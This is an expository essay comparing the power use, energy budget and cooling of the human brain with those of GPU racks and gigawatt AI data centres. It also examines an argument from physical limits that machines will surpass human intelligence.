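# Energy and heat constraints of biological brains and of GPU clusters used for AI training

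## The quantities needed to compare a brain with a GPU cluster

A human brain and a cluster of GPUs both use energy to process information and have to get rid of the resulting heat. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed for drawing images that AI companies now use by the thousand to train their models. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 15 to 20 watts, less than an old incandescent light bulb. The largest AI sites can draw about a gigawatt, or a billion watts, which is more than San Diego consumes on average. A company with money and a power connection can enlarge a cluster by adding machines, which nobody can do with a living brain.

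Some AI forecasters conclude from this contrast that machines will far exceed human intelligence. Testing that conclusion takes a little physics and careful use of units, because "more powerful" can refer to several quantities.

### One brain, one chip, one rack, one site

Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives the human brain 86 billion neurons and a mass of 1.4 kg, while *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* gives 1.5 kg and 1.5 litres. Brain tissue is about as dense as water, so its mass in kilograms is close to its volume in litres. Textbooks long gave 100 billion neurons, but Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reported that none of the senior neuroscientists she asked could name an original source for that figure. Her laboratory reduces brain regions to a uniform suspension and counts the cells. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six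 billion and counting*, questioned whether anyone really knows the number, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended it. The old and new figures differ by about 15%, which hardly matters beside ratios that run into the millions.

The basic unit of a GPU cluster is the accelerator, a chip package built for the arithmetic of neural networks. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra accelerator joins two pieces of silicon with 208 billion transistors in total. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists the accelerator's power rating as 1,400 watts. A rack is a cabinet of accelerators wired together, and the GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell Ultra accelerators. According to the server maker HPE, the rack is 2.5 metres tall, weighs 3,300 pounds (about 1,500 kg) and has a thermal design power, the heat load its cooling must handle, of 132 kilowatts. Elsewhere, HPE gives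 a range of 132 to 140 kilowatts.

For a whole site, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at about 946. These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is far from certain. The figures cover the power capacity of the computing hardware but not its cooling, and a site may run below full capacity or use only some of its machines for a given training run.

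| System | Power | Number of 20-watt brains with the same total power |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 15–20 W | 1 |
| Accelerator (Blackwell Ultra) | 1,400 W | 70 |
| Rack (GB300 NVL72) | 132–140 kW | about 7,000 |
| Site (New Carlisle) | about 1,037 MW | about 52 million |

### Power, energy, heat and temperature

Energy is the capacity to move or warm things, and its unit is the joule. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules a day, or about 410 kilocalories of food. Heat is energy that flows from a hotter thing to a cooler one. Temperature determines the direction of that flow, but it doesn't measure how much thermal energy a thing holds. A lit match is much hotter than a warm bath but holds far less thermal energy.

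Nearly all the energy that enters a brain or a chip leaves it as heat, so a cluster that draws a gigawatt of electricity gives off about a gigawatt of heat. Neurons spend much of their energy pumping charged atoms across their membranes. The atoms flow back, and the energy ends up warming the tissue. The nerve signals that leave the brain carry almost none of this energy, since muscles burn their own fuel. In a chip, each operation charges and discharges microscopic wires and transistors, and the current heats the material it passes through. The data that leaves through the cables carries a tiny share of the power, and the stored bits of an answer or a trained AI model hold almost no energy.

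If no heat escaped, a 1.4 kg brain producing 20 watts would warm by one degree Celsius about every four minutes, assuming it takes 3,600 joules to warm a kilogram of tissue by one degree. The rack would warm by one degree in about six seconds if we treat it as 1,500 kg of mostly steel and copper, and its chips would heat up much faster than its frame.

Two further quantities describe how concentrated the heat is. Power density is watts per litre or per kilogram. It is about 14 watts per litre for the brain and about 83 for the GB300 rack, whose volume includes its frame and the empty space inside. Heat flux is the watts leaving each square centimetre of a surface. If every dimension of an object doubles while its power density stays the same, it produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface, so its heat flux doubles.

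### The two cooling relations

Most of what follows about cooling rests on two formulas. The first gives the heat that a moving fluid carries away:

**P = (ρ × c × Q) × ΔT**

Here P is the heat removed each second, in watts, ρ is the density of the fluid (blood, water or air), c is its specific heat (the joules needed to warm one kilogram by one degree), Q is the volume that flows past each second, and ΔT is the rise in the fluid's temperature between entry and exit.

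By HPE's figures, liquid carries away about 90% of the GB300 rack's heat, or roughly 119 kilowatts. A litre of water absorbs about 4,200 joules per degree, so if the water warms by 10 degrees on its way through, the rack needs about 2.8 litres per second. A litre of air absorbs only about 1.2 joules per degree, so removing the same heat with the same temperature rise would take about 10 cubic metres of air per second, through a cabinet 60 centimetres wide.

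The second formula gives the temperature difference across a barrier, such as the lid of a chip or the bone of a skull:

**ΔT = P × R**

R is the thermal resistance of the barrier, in degrees per watt. For a flat layer, it equals the thickness divided by the product of the layer's area and thermal conductivity, so thin, wide, conductive layers have the lowest resistance. When heat crosses several layers in turn, their resistances add.

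NVIDIA's newest accelerator, Rubin, shows how low the thermal resistance between chip and coolant must be. NVIDIA specifies coolant that enters the rack at 45 °C. If the silicon must stay below 85 °C, and we ignore the warming of the coolant itself, the chip can be at most 40 °C hotter than the coolant. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that the company raised the chip's power rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts. This lowers the largest tolerable resistance from 0.022 to 0.017 °C per watt, so the cooling system must transfer heat from the chip more effectively.

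Together, the two relations give the temperature of the hottest point as the temperature of the incoming fluid, plus the warming of the fluid, plus the rise across the barriers. Blood enters the brain at about 37 °C, and brain tissue can tolerate only a few degrees more, so even the coolant entering a Rubin rack is hot enough to kill it.

### How brains and chips compute

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a thin fibre called the axon. A synapse is the contact point where one neuron's axon influences another cell, mostly by releasing chemicals. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses figures of 0.1 to 1 quadrillion synapses in a human brain and an average of 0.7 spikes per second from each neuron.

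A chip's work is easier to count than a brain's. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A FLOP/s rating means little without the number format. Chips can store numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but easier to process. NVIDIA rates one Rubin accelerator at 4 petaFLOP/s (4 × 10¹⁵) in the 16-bit format BF16, 17.5 in the 8-bit format FP8 and 35 in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4. These are dense figures, meaning the chip carries out every operation counted. A sparse figure also includes operations the chip skips because a number is zero or close to it, and NVIDIA advertises 50 petaFLOP/s on that basis.

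Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by running large amounts of data through the model and correcting its errors. Inference is the use of the model afterwards. Brains do not separate the two, since, as Olin-Ammentorp notes, they can absorb new information and apply it immediately. This makes it hard to say which part of a brain's energy use should be compared with the energy used in a training run.

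### Energy efficiency, volume density and total throughput

Comparing 20 watts with 1,400 watts shows only which system uses more power. Comparing efficiency requires dividing the power by the work done, as Olin-Ammentorp points out in discussing a common claim that AI is inefficient. Three measures are useful here, each for a different purpose.

Energy efficiency is operations per joule. Volume density is operations per second per litre, and it depends heavily on whether the litres include only the chip, the rack, or the building with its pumps. Total throughput is operations per second for the whole system, however big or hungry it is. For the GB300 rack at its peak dense 4-bit rate, they come to about 8 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per litre of rack, and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in total. Simple multiplication connects them:

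**total throughput = energy efficiency × power = volume density × volume**

A system can therefore be less efficient than another per joule and per litre and still perform more operations per second in total. Suppose device A fills one litre, draws 10 watts and performs 1,000 operations per second, while device B fills 10 litres, draws 100 watts and performs 100 operations per second. A is a hundred times better per joule and per litre. But a million B devices together perform 100 million operations per second, 100,000 times as many as A, while drawing 100 megawatts and filling a warehouse.

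The million B boxes count as one system only if they can work on one problem together, which depends on the interconnect, the wiring that carries signals between them. A million copies of A, connected the same way, would outperform the million of B tenfold on a tenth of the power. The B system outperforms A only because A comes as a single unit that nobody can enlarge or merge with others.

AI companies compete on total throughput at least as much as on the other two quantities. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100, an older NVIDIA accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the leading site of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents and projects 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. NVIDIA has changed its sales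 pitch to match and now presents a 100-megawatt site as its unit instead of a chip, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Such a site holds 40,000 Rubin accelerators, or 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the other equipment.

### The argument from physical limits

In December 2025, Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI (artificial general intelligence) scientist of Google DeepMind, compared the brain with a data centre in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, an episode of Google DeepMind: The Podcast. He said the brain weighs a few pounds, uses about 20 watts, signals at 100 to 200 hertz and sends its signals at about 30 metres per second. A data centre can weigh several million pounds, use 200 megawatts, signal at 10 billion hertz and send its signals at the speed of light. He put the data centre's advantage at "six, seven,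 maybe eight orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) on all four measures, and concluded that human intelligence can't be the upper limit.

His arithmetic is about right, but his power figure is already out of date, since a gigawatt cluster draws five times as much. None of the four ratios measures computation. Watts and pounds measure a system's power use and weight, while frequency and signal speed affect how fast its parts can work and how far apart they can sit. The four ratios also can't be multiplied into a single advantage, because the extra watts and pounds belong to the same extra machines.

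A magazine article from SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, supplies the reason for the brain's small numbers: the skull limits its size and the body limits its energy, while an AI is limited only by the number of its processors. Adding heat, the full argument runs like this:

1. Food, heat and birth hold down the power and the size of a human brain. This concerns the watts and litres available to it, and so its total throughput. It implies nothing about how well a brain uses each joule or each litre.
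2. Clusters escape these limits, because their owners can add machines, electricity and coolant. This again concerns total throughput.
3. A cluster can therefore perform more computation than a brain. Here energy efficiency comes in as well, since a bad enough machine could waste its entire advantage in power.
4. With more computation, a machine can become more intelligent than any person. None of the three measures covers this step.

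The third step has a wide margin. With as much power as 52 million brains use, the New Carlisle site could be a million times less efficient than a brain and still perform about fifty times as many operations per second as one brain, provided its machines could work together. Its actual efficiency relative to a brain depends on the brain-equivalent, the number of FLOP/s assumed to match one human brain, and estimates of that number differ by several powers of ten.

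The fourth step differs from the others because it depends on what people know how to do with the hardware. Legg included this condition in his forecast, since he expects AI to pass human intelligence as researchers better understand how to build intelligent systems.

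## How the brain's energy is supplied and spent

The argument from physical limits begins with the claim that food restricts the power of a human brain. The blood may deliver too little fuel to each neuron, or the animal may find too little food to keep so many neurons alive. To tell which limit is tighter, we need to trace energy from the blood to a single neural spike, and then consider how many hours a day an ape spends eating.

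### From glucose to ion pumps

The brain's main fuel is glucose, a sugar that its cells burn with oxygen. Blood delivers both through capillaries, the thinnest vessels, and Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) puts their total length in the brain at about 400 miles. But *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (Karbowski, 2014) reports that a neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has on average only about 10 micrometres of capillary.

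Cells first convert the energy in glucose into ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a small molecule that releases energy when a cell splits it. One molecule of glucose yields about 30 molecules of ATP. Mitochondria, the compartments that make most of a cell's ATP, account for about 90% of a mammal's oxygen use. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* estimates that a fifth of this mitochondrial oxygen use produces no ATP, because protons leak across a membrane and warm the cell instead.

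In neurons, the sodium-potassium pump, a protein in the cell membrane, uses the most ATP. For each ATP molecule it uses, the pump pushes three sodium ions (charged atoms) out of the cell and pulls two potassium ions in. This maintains the resting potential, a negative voltage inside the cell relative to the outside, often about −60 millivolts (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*).

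During a spike, channels open and let the ions flow back across the membrane. Sodium rushes in and reverses the voltage, then potassium flows out and restores it. At most synapses the spike then releases glutamate, which opens channels in the receiving cell and lets in about 100 ions for each molecule released. These flows use no ATP, but the pumps then use it to push the ions back. Membranes also leak ions while a neuron is silent, so the pumps run constantly.

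### Fifteen watts or twenty

The oxygen a brain uses gives its power. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties*, give 3 to 3.5 mL per 100 grams of tissue per minute at rest, and each millilitre releases about 20 joules when it burns glucose. For a 1.4 kg brain at the upper value:

**14 × 3.5 mL × 20 J/mL = 980 joules per minute ≈ 16 watts**

The lower value gives 14 watts, as does the heat production of about 0.6 joules per gram per minute that Wang and colleagues report. To reach 20 watts, a brain of this size would need about 4.3 mL of oxygen per 100 grams per minute, well above their range.

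One way to arrive at 20 watts is to calculate from the brain's glucose use instead of its oxygen use. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, uses a median of 77 milligrams of glucose per minute for the whole brain, which would release 20 watts if the brain burned all of it. But the brain doesn't burn all the glucose it takes up. According to Wang and colleagues, the brain accounts for 25% of the body's glucose use and only 20% of its oxygen use, and some of the excess glucose leaves as lactate or goes into building molecules. Another way is to round the body's resting power up to 100 watts and take 20% of it. By the same rule, the brain of an adult who uses 80 watts at rest uses 16 watts.

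Chiel and colleagues still put the brain's power use at "about 20 W" in 2026. The difference between this figure and measured values is trivial compared with the power of a gigawatt cluster, but it matters more when counting ATP molecules, so the calculations below start from measured rates of fuel use.

Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, reports that a mental task often adds less than 5% to the brain's resting energy consumption. A brain at rest is therefore already running near its normal full power.

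### The energy budget

The standard way to estimate how the brain spends its energy is to count ions. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates how many sodium ions enter a rodent neuron during each kind of event, divides by three to get the ATP needed to pump them out, and multiplies by how often the event happens. A spike uses 384 million molecules of ATP, and the glutamate signalling it sets off uses another 328 million. At an assumed 4 spikes per second, and with the resting potential included, the total is about 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Measurements in rat cortex range from 33 to 50, and they should be higher than the estimate because they include housekeeping, which the ion count leaves out. This agreement is good evidence that the basic method works.

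However, the estimate of how much sodium enters during a spike was too high. Some sodium flows in while potassium is already flowing out, so the two currents partly cancel and the neuron needs more sodium than the minimum. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied the minimum by four, a factor from work on the squid giant axon, but later recordings showed that mammalian neurons waste far less. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) replaced the four with 1.24 for the cortex, which cuts the energy used per spike to about a third and reverses the order of the two largest items in the budget.

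| Use of energy in rodent cortex | Attwell and Laughlin, share of signalling energy | Howarth and colleagues, share of signalling energy | Howarth and colleagues, share of all energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 16% |
| Synapses | 40% | 59% | 44% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% | 15% |
| Housekeeping | not counted | not counted | 25% |

The correction worsened the match with measurements. Even with housekeeping included, the revised total is 27 micromoles per gram per minute, which is below the measured range. Howarth and colleagues think the most likely cause is housekeeping, which earlier studies put at between 25% of the energy used in rodent cortex and 50% in the whole brain. Synapses may also use some of the missing energy. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that budgets underestimate the energy needed to recycle vesicles, the tiny packets in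 which an axon stores its glutamate.

Housekeeping is everything a neuron would have to do even if it never signalled. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one process at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain and measured how much oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the cell's internal skeleton used the most energy, with 25% for one type of filament and 22% for another. Making fats used 18%, and making proteins used little. A slice in a dish probably signals much less than a living brain, so these percentages will be too high for an awake animal.

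The brain's energy use can also be divided between computing and sending the results elsewhere. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, count a neuron's activity as computation roughly until it has finished adding up its inputs, and as communication after that. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, attributes 0.1 watts of ATP to computation in the whole cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication.

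Estimates of how the brain's energy divides between computation and communication differ. By Levy and Calvert's figures, computation uses about 3% of the combined energy, while Howarth and colleagues attribute half of all signalling energy to the receiving side of synapses, where a neuron collects its inputs. The first budget is for humans and the second for rats, but I doubt that species explains much of the gap. Scientific American gives another split, with four fifths of the cortex's energy going to communication. The safer conclusion is that moving signals takes more energy than most people would guess, and that the exact ratio depends on what one counts as computation.

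### How the budget caps the firing rate

Lennie ran the calculation in the other direction. He started from the energy that the human cortex is known to use and asked how many spikes it could pay for:

1. The cortex weighs about 475 grams and uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose, this makes 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute.
2. Drugs that stop the sodium-potassium pump cut energy use by about half, so the pump gets 1.7 × 10²¹.
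3. The resting potentials of 19 billion neurons, and of the glial cells that support them, take 1.3 × 10²¹. This leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
4. Shared out, that is about 3.4 × 10⁸ ATP per neuron per second. Reversing the ion flows of one spike, including those it causes at synapses, takes 2.2 × 10⁹.

Dividing the two numbers in the last step gives an average across the whole cortex of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or one spike every six seconds. Single neurons can fire much faster for short periods, and in monkeys they can reach 100 spikes per second. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, with all the others silent.

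Lennie's low estimate of the average firing rate is uncertain. He calculates the energy available for spikes by subtracting one large quantity from another, so modest errors in either have a large effect on the result. If the pump uses 60% of the cortex's ATP instead of 50%, the average almost doubles, to 0.3 spikes per second. Lennie also scaled his energy figures from Attwell and Laughlin's, before the correction of 2012. Applying the newer factor of 1.24 lowers the energy used per spike to about 1.6 × 10⁹ ATP and raises the average to 0.22 spikes per second. Raichle cites estimates, which he treats with caution, that signalling uses 60 to 80% of the brain's energy, whereas spiking uses about 13% of the cortex's energy in Lennie's budget.

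None of this raises the limit on average firing rates by much. When Lennie shifted all his assumptions toward lower energy use per spike, he got 0.94 spikes per second. Even a cortex that used all its ATP for spikes, with none left for resting potentials or housekeeping, would average only about 1.7 spikes per second at the corrected energy per spike. AI Impacts also concluded from Lennie's analysis that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one spike per second. Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 0.7 spikes per second is below this limit.

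Lennie estimates that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses, yet a gram of human cortex burns glucose at only a third of the rate of rat cortex. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If each neuron gets about the same amount of energy and each human spike uses more, human neurons must fire less often than rat neurons.

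### The price of a brain to the body

The adult brain makes up about 2% of body mass and uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. The share is far larger early in life. Scientific American gives 65% for newborns, Quanta Magazine gives close to 50% for infants, and Jamadar (2025) gives up to half of the body's basal needs at its peak in early childhood.

Part of the reason is that a child has a large brain relative to its body, and the other part is how densely synapses are packed in that brain. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, found that the energy used per synapse stays nearly constant within a brain region as an animal grows up. In primate cortex, each synapse uses between 5,000 and 9,000 molecules of glucose per second. So when a young brain has more synapses per gram than an adult brain, each gram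 needs more energy.

Herculano-Houzel's fixed allowance per neuron has a similar consequence for evolution, since a species that doubles its neurons roughly doubles the cost of its brain. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons in human evolution*, turned this into a model of how long a primate has to eat each day:

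**hours of feeding = (70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N) ÷ energy eaten per hour**

M is body mass in kilograms and N is the number of neurons in billions. The first term is the usual formula for a mammal's basal metabolism in kilocalories per day, and the second adds 6 kilocalories per day for every billion neurons. The energy a wild primate eats per hour grows more slowly with body mass than the first term does, to the power of about 0.53. A heavier primate therefore has to eat for longer to maintain its body, and has less time left to eat enough to supply its brain.

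Great apes forage for up to eight hours a day, which in the model is roughly the most a primate can sustain. With eight hours of foraging, a 25 kg primate could support at most 53 billion neurons, and a 75 kg primate only 30 billion. These limits fit real apes fairly well, since they have 20 to 40 billion neurons and use about 9% of their calories on them. A 70 kg human with 86 billion neurons would need to forage for 9.3 hours a day on an ape's raw diet.

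Such a human needs about 1,690 kilocalories a day for the body and 516 for the brain, so 9.3 hours of feeding means eating about 240 kilocalories per hour. To finish in eight hours, our ancestors would have had to eat about 16% more energy per hour than the model assumes. That gap is small, and the model's figure for the brain, equal to 25 watts, is higher than even the usual estimate. With 16 watts, the feeding time falls to about 8.5 hours. The formula for the body is also based on whole animals, which already include a brain of ordinary size, so the model counts part of the brain's energy use twice. The trade-off between body and brain looks real to me, but the model is too rough to prove that a large human brain was impossible on raw food.

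### Did cooking pay for it?

Herculano-Houzel argues that cooking made up for the missing hours, because it softens food and makes more of its energy digestible. The primatologist Richard Wrangham had earlier proposed cooking as the key to human evolution. According to *Scientific American*, our ancestors began to cook around 1.5 million years ago, about when brains grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons in *Homo habilis* to 60 billion in *Homo erectus*.

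The biggest problem for the cooking hypothesis is the dating of early fire use. Roebroeks and Villa (2011), in *On the earliest evidence for habitual use of fire in Europe*, found no good evidence of regular fire use in Europe before about 400,000 to 300,000 years ago. Africa has older but sparse traces. Fires in the open leave little behind, so a lack of hearths is only weak evidence against early cooking.

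Cornélio and colleagues (2016) challenged the hypothesis more directly in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*. They built a similar model and found that the number of neurons a hominin could feed depended much more on how efficiently it foraged than on its body mass. They also argued that brain volume grew steadily in the fossil record, with no jump where evidence of fire appears. When they fed mice raw and cooked meat, they saw no gain in available calories from cooking. This result contradicts *Energetic consequences of thermal and nonthermal food processing* (Carmody, Weintraub and Wrangham, 2011), which reported that mice got more energy from meat and sweet potatoes when the food was cooked.

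Whichever mouse experiment is right, more meat, better tools or pounding roots with a stone could have closed a 16% shortfall, so the shortfall isn't evidence for cooking in particular.

### Or a smaller gut?

*The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (Aiello and Wheeler, 1995) proposes that humans can support very large brains on a basal metabolic rate about normal for a mammal of their size because their guts are small. Aiello and Wheeler estimated that a 65 kg human has a brain about 850 grams heavier than expected and a gut about 780 grams lighter. Both tissues use 11 to 12 watts per kilogram, so the smaller gut saves about 9.5 watts, roughly what the extra brain tissue uses. A small gut requires rich, easily digested food, so on this view a better diet came first and freed the energy for the brain.

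Aiello and Wheeler's proposed trade-off between brain and gut size hasn't held up as a general rule. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, compared the organs of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After correcting for fat-free body mass, they found that species with larger brains did not have smaller guts. Aiello and Wheeler had worked with fewer species and less reliable organ weights.

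An experiment on fish gave the idea some support. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy reveals costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. The large-brained lines developed smaller guts and had fewer offspring. So a trade-off between brain and gut size can occur, even if mammals in general have met the energy needs of larger brains in other ways.

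Humans may also have increased their total energy supply. Pontzer and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size*, measured daily energy use in humans and great apes and found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees of the same body size. This is close to the energy a 20-watt brain uses in a day, though the match may be a coincidence. The finding also weakens the premise of the expensive-tissue hypothesis, because an animal that uses more energy overall doesn't have to reduce another organ's energy use to supply its brain.

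### Which limit is tighter?

For a person with enough to eat, the energy supply to each neuron limits firing more tightly than food does. Lennie calculated that if the average firing rate rose to 1.8 spikes per second, about eleven times his estimate of the actual rate, the cortex alone would use as much energy as the whole brain uses now. Since the cortex currently takes 44% of the total, the increase would be about 11 watts, or 230 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in two large bananas. Eating that much more doesn't make the brain fire more. The brain's vessels and cells keep its overall rate of energy use nearly constant, and the brain mostly shifts blood towards whichever region is busy.

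This rate is probably below the maximum that blood could deliver. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to viewing a flickering pattern, so capillaries can supply considerably more in one region. It is unclear whether they could do so throughout the brain at once, and the blood would also have to carry away the extra heat.

For our ancestors, the order was probably the reverse. Foraging yielded about 240 kilocalories per hour, so those two bananas' worth of energy meant almost another hour of foraging every day, when they may already have been foraging for nearly as long as they could. Scarce food may well be why neurons evolved to use so little energy each. It also limited the number of neurons, and this second limit has since loosened. Another 86 billion neurons would use about 400 kilocalories a day, which is easy to buy today, though eating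 more doesn't make an adult brain grow them.

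## How the brain gets rid of its heat

Blood supplies the brain with glucose and oxygen and also carries away its heat. A brain that used more energy would give off more heat, and in principle it could overheat long before it ran out of fuel.

### From the neurons to the skin

Blood arrives in the brain slightly cooler than the deep tissue. It warms to the tissue's temperature almost at once in the capillaries, because they are so thin. It then drains through the jugular veins to the heart, where it mixes with blood from the rest of the body. The brain's heat, about 15 watts, then leaves with the rest of the body's heat, mostly through the skin and partly in the breath as warm air and water vapour.

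Skin that is warmer than its surroundings loses heat by radiation and by warming the air. When the surroundings are hotter, the skin gains heat and only evaporation cools the body. Evaporating a litre of sweat takes about 2.4 million joules, so a person who sweats 1.5 litres an hour can lose up to 1,000 watts by evaporation.

A more direct route would be straight out through the skull. In a solid ball that produces heat evenly and loses it only at the surface, the centre is hotter than the surface by

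**ΔT = q × r² ÷ (6 × k)**

Here q is the heat produced per cubic metre, r is the radius and k is the thermal conductivity. A 1.4-litre ball has a radius of about 7 cm, and 15.4 watts spread through it is 11,000 watts per cubic metre. *How does blood regulate cerebral temperatures during hypothermia?* (Blowers, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) uses a conductivity of 0.49 watts per metre per degree for brain tissue. The centre of a brain without blood flow would then settle at about 18 °C above its surface temperature, which would kill the brain.

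In a living brain, conduction matters only near the surface. If the scalp is cold, the tissue beneath it loses heat outwards, but arterial blood keeps rewarming that tissue. The model in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (Karbowski, 2009) shows the influence of the surface shrinking by a factor of 2.7 with every 4 mm of depth in a human brain, so less than 1% of it remains at 2 cm. *Thermal Regulation of the Brain* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2016) likewise reports that air temperature does not affect tissue deeper than 2 to 3 cm unless the blood changes temperature too.

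Doctors would like to cool injured brains through the scalp. Blowers and colleagues simulated this with a model that includes branching arteries and veins, in which warm and cool blood flow past each other in opposite directions. This counterflow lets the cooling reach deeper than in older, less detailed models, but lowering the scalp from 33.5 °C to 10 °C still cooled the core of the simulated adult brain by less than half a degree.

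### The heat balance in numbers

The fluid formula, P = (ρ × c × Q) × ΔT, gives how much the blood warms. When the brain uses 3.3 mL of oxygen per 100 grams of tissue per minute, which is within the measured range, it releases 0.66 joules of heat per gram per minute, or 15.4 watts for the whole brain.

About 50 mL of blood flows through each 100 grams of brain per minute, or 0.7 litres per minute for the whole organ. A litre of blood absorbs about 4,000 joules per degree. The blood should therefore warm by

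**15.4 W ÷ (0.0117 L/s × 4,000 J/L/°C) ≈ 0.33 °C**

The 2014 review by Wang and colleagues gives a measured difference of about 0.3 °C between jugular and arterial blood, and *Thermoregulatory responses in exercising rats* cites 0.33 °C for people at rest. So blood flow removes nearly all of the brain's heat, and little escapes through the skull.

The table shows what would happen if the brain used ten times as much power, with the same blood flow and with ten times the flow.

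| | Heat | Blood flow | Warming of the blood | Oxygen taken from 100 mL of blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's brain | 15.4 W | 0.7 L/min | 0.33 °C | 6.6 mL |
| Ten times the power, same flow | 154 W | 0.7 L/min | 3.3 °C | 66 mL |
| Ten times the power, ten times the flow | 154 W | 7 L/min | 0.33 °C | 6.6 mL |

The middle case would bring the brain to more than 40 °C, about as hot as in a high fever. But it can't happen, because the brain makes its heat by burning fuel with oxygen from the same blood that cools it. Each 100 mL of arterial blood carries only about 20 mL of oxygen, and each millilitre of oxygen used releases 20 joules. A brain that used all of it would release 400 joules into each 100 mL of blood, enough to warm that blood by 1 °C.

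*Measuring brain temperature without a thermometer* uses the same reasoning in its formula, where the temperature of resting tissue equals arterial blood temperature plus a term proportional to oxygen use divided by blood flow. Heat conduction to and from neighbouring tissue changes the result somewhat, mainly near the surface.

In the last case, the heart pumps enough extra blood to keep the brain cool. According to *Heat, Hydration and the Human Brain, Heart and Skeletal Muscles*, the brain receives about 15% of the blood that a resting heart pumps, which puts the total at about 5 litres per minute. With 7 litres for the brain and a little over 4 for everything else, the heart would have to pump more than 11 litres per minute. Healthy hearts can do that during exercise, but this heart would have to do it day and night. The body would also have to shed another 139 watts of heat. If sweating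 removed all of that extra heat, the person would need to drink about five more litres of water a day.

Blood is barely cooler than the brain because so much of it flows through. If the tissue produced more heat, the temperature difference would grow and each litre of blood would carry more heat away. *Lactate shuttling as an allostatic means of thermoregulation in the brain* suggests that blood may be a poor coolant because the difference is small, but this seems to get the causality backwards.

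### Five degrees of margin

Neurons work properly only within a narrow range of temperatures. According to Wang and colleagues' 2014 review, changes of 1 °C or less can alter how parts of the nervous system function. Normal swings in brain temperature stay within about 3 °C. Proteins and fats begin to break down at about 45 °C, but Karbowski puts the highest temperature that mammalian brains can sustain without harm at about 42 °C.

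Temperature matters because it changes the speed of every chemical reaction in a cell. In the brain, a rise of 10 °C makes reactions about 2.3 times as fast on average, or 9% faster per degree. Certain dopamine-releasing neurons in mice are more sensitive. Within the normal temperature range, their firing rate rises by 14% per degree, equivalent to 3.7 times per 10 °C. When people's body temperature falls to 34 or 35 °C, they fail to store about 70% of the information they would normally remember.

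Blood reaches the brain at 37 °C, only 5 °C below Karbowski's limit of 42 °C, whereas a Rubin chip can run 40 °C hotter than its coolant. The brain's own heat takes up a third of a degree of that 5 °C margin. In a person with a body temperature of 40 °C, the margin is only 2 °C before the brain adds any heat.

Cooler blood would leave more room for the brain to warm up, but a warm body has advantages. It can lose heat to warm air without sweating, and its neurons may use less energy. *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials* reports that the total sodium entering a neuron through its spikes, which pumps must then use energy to remove, is lowest at about 37 °C.

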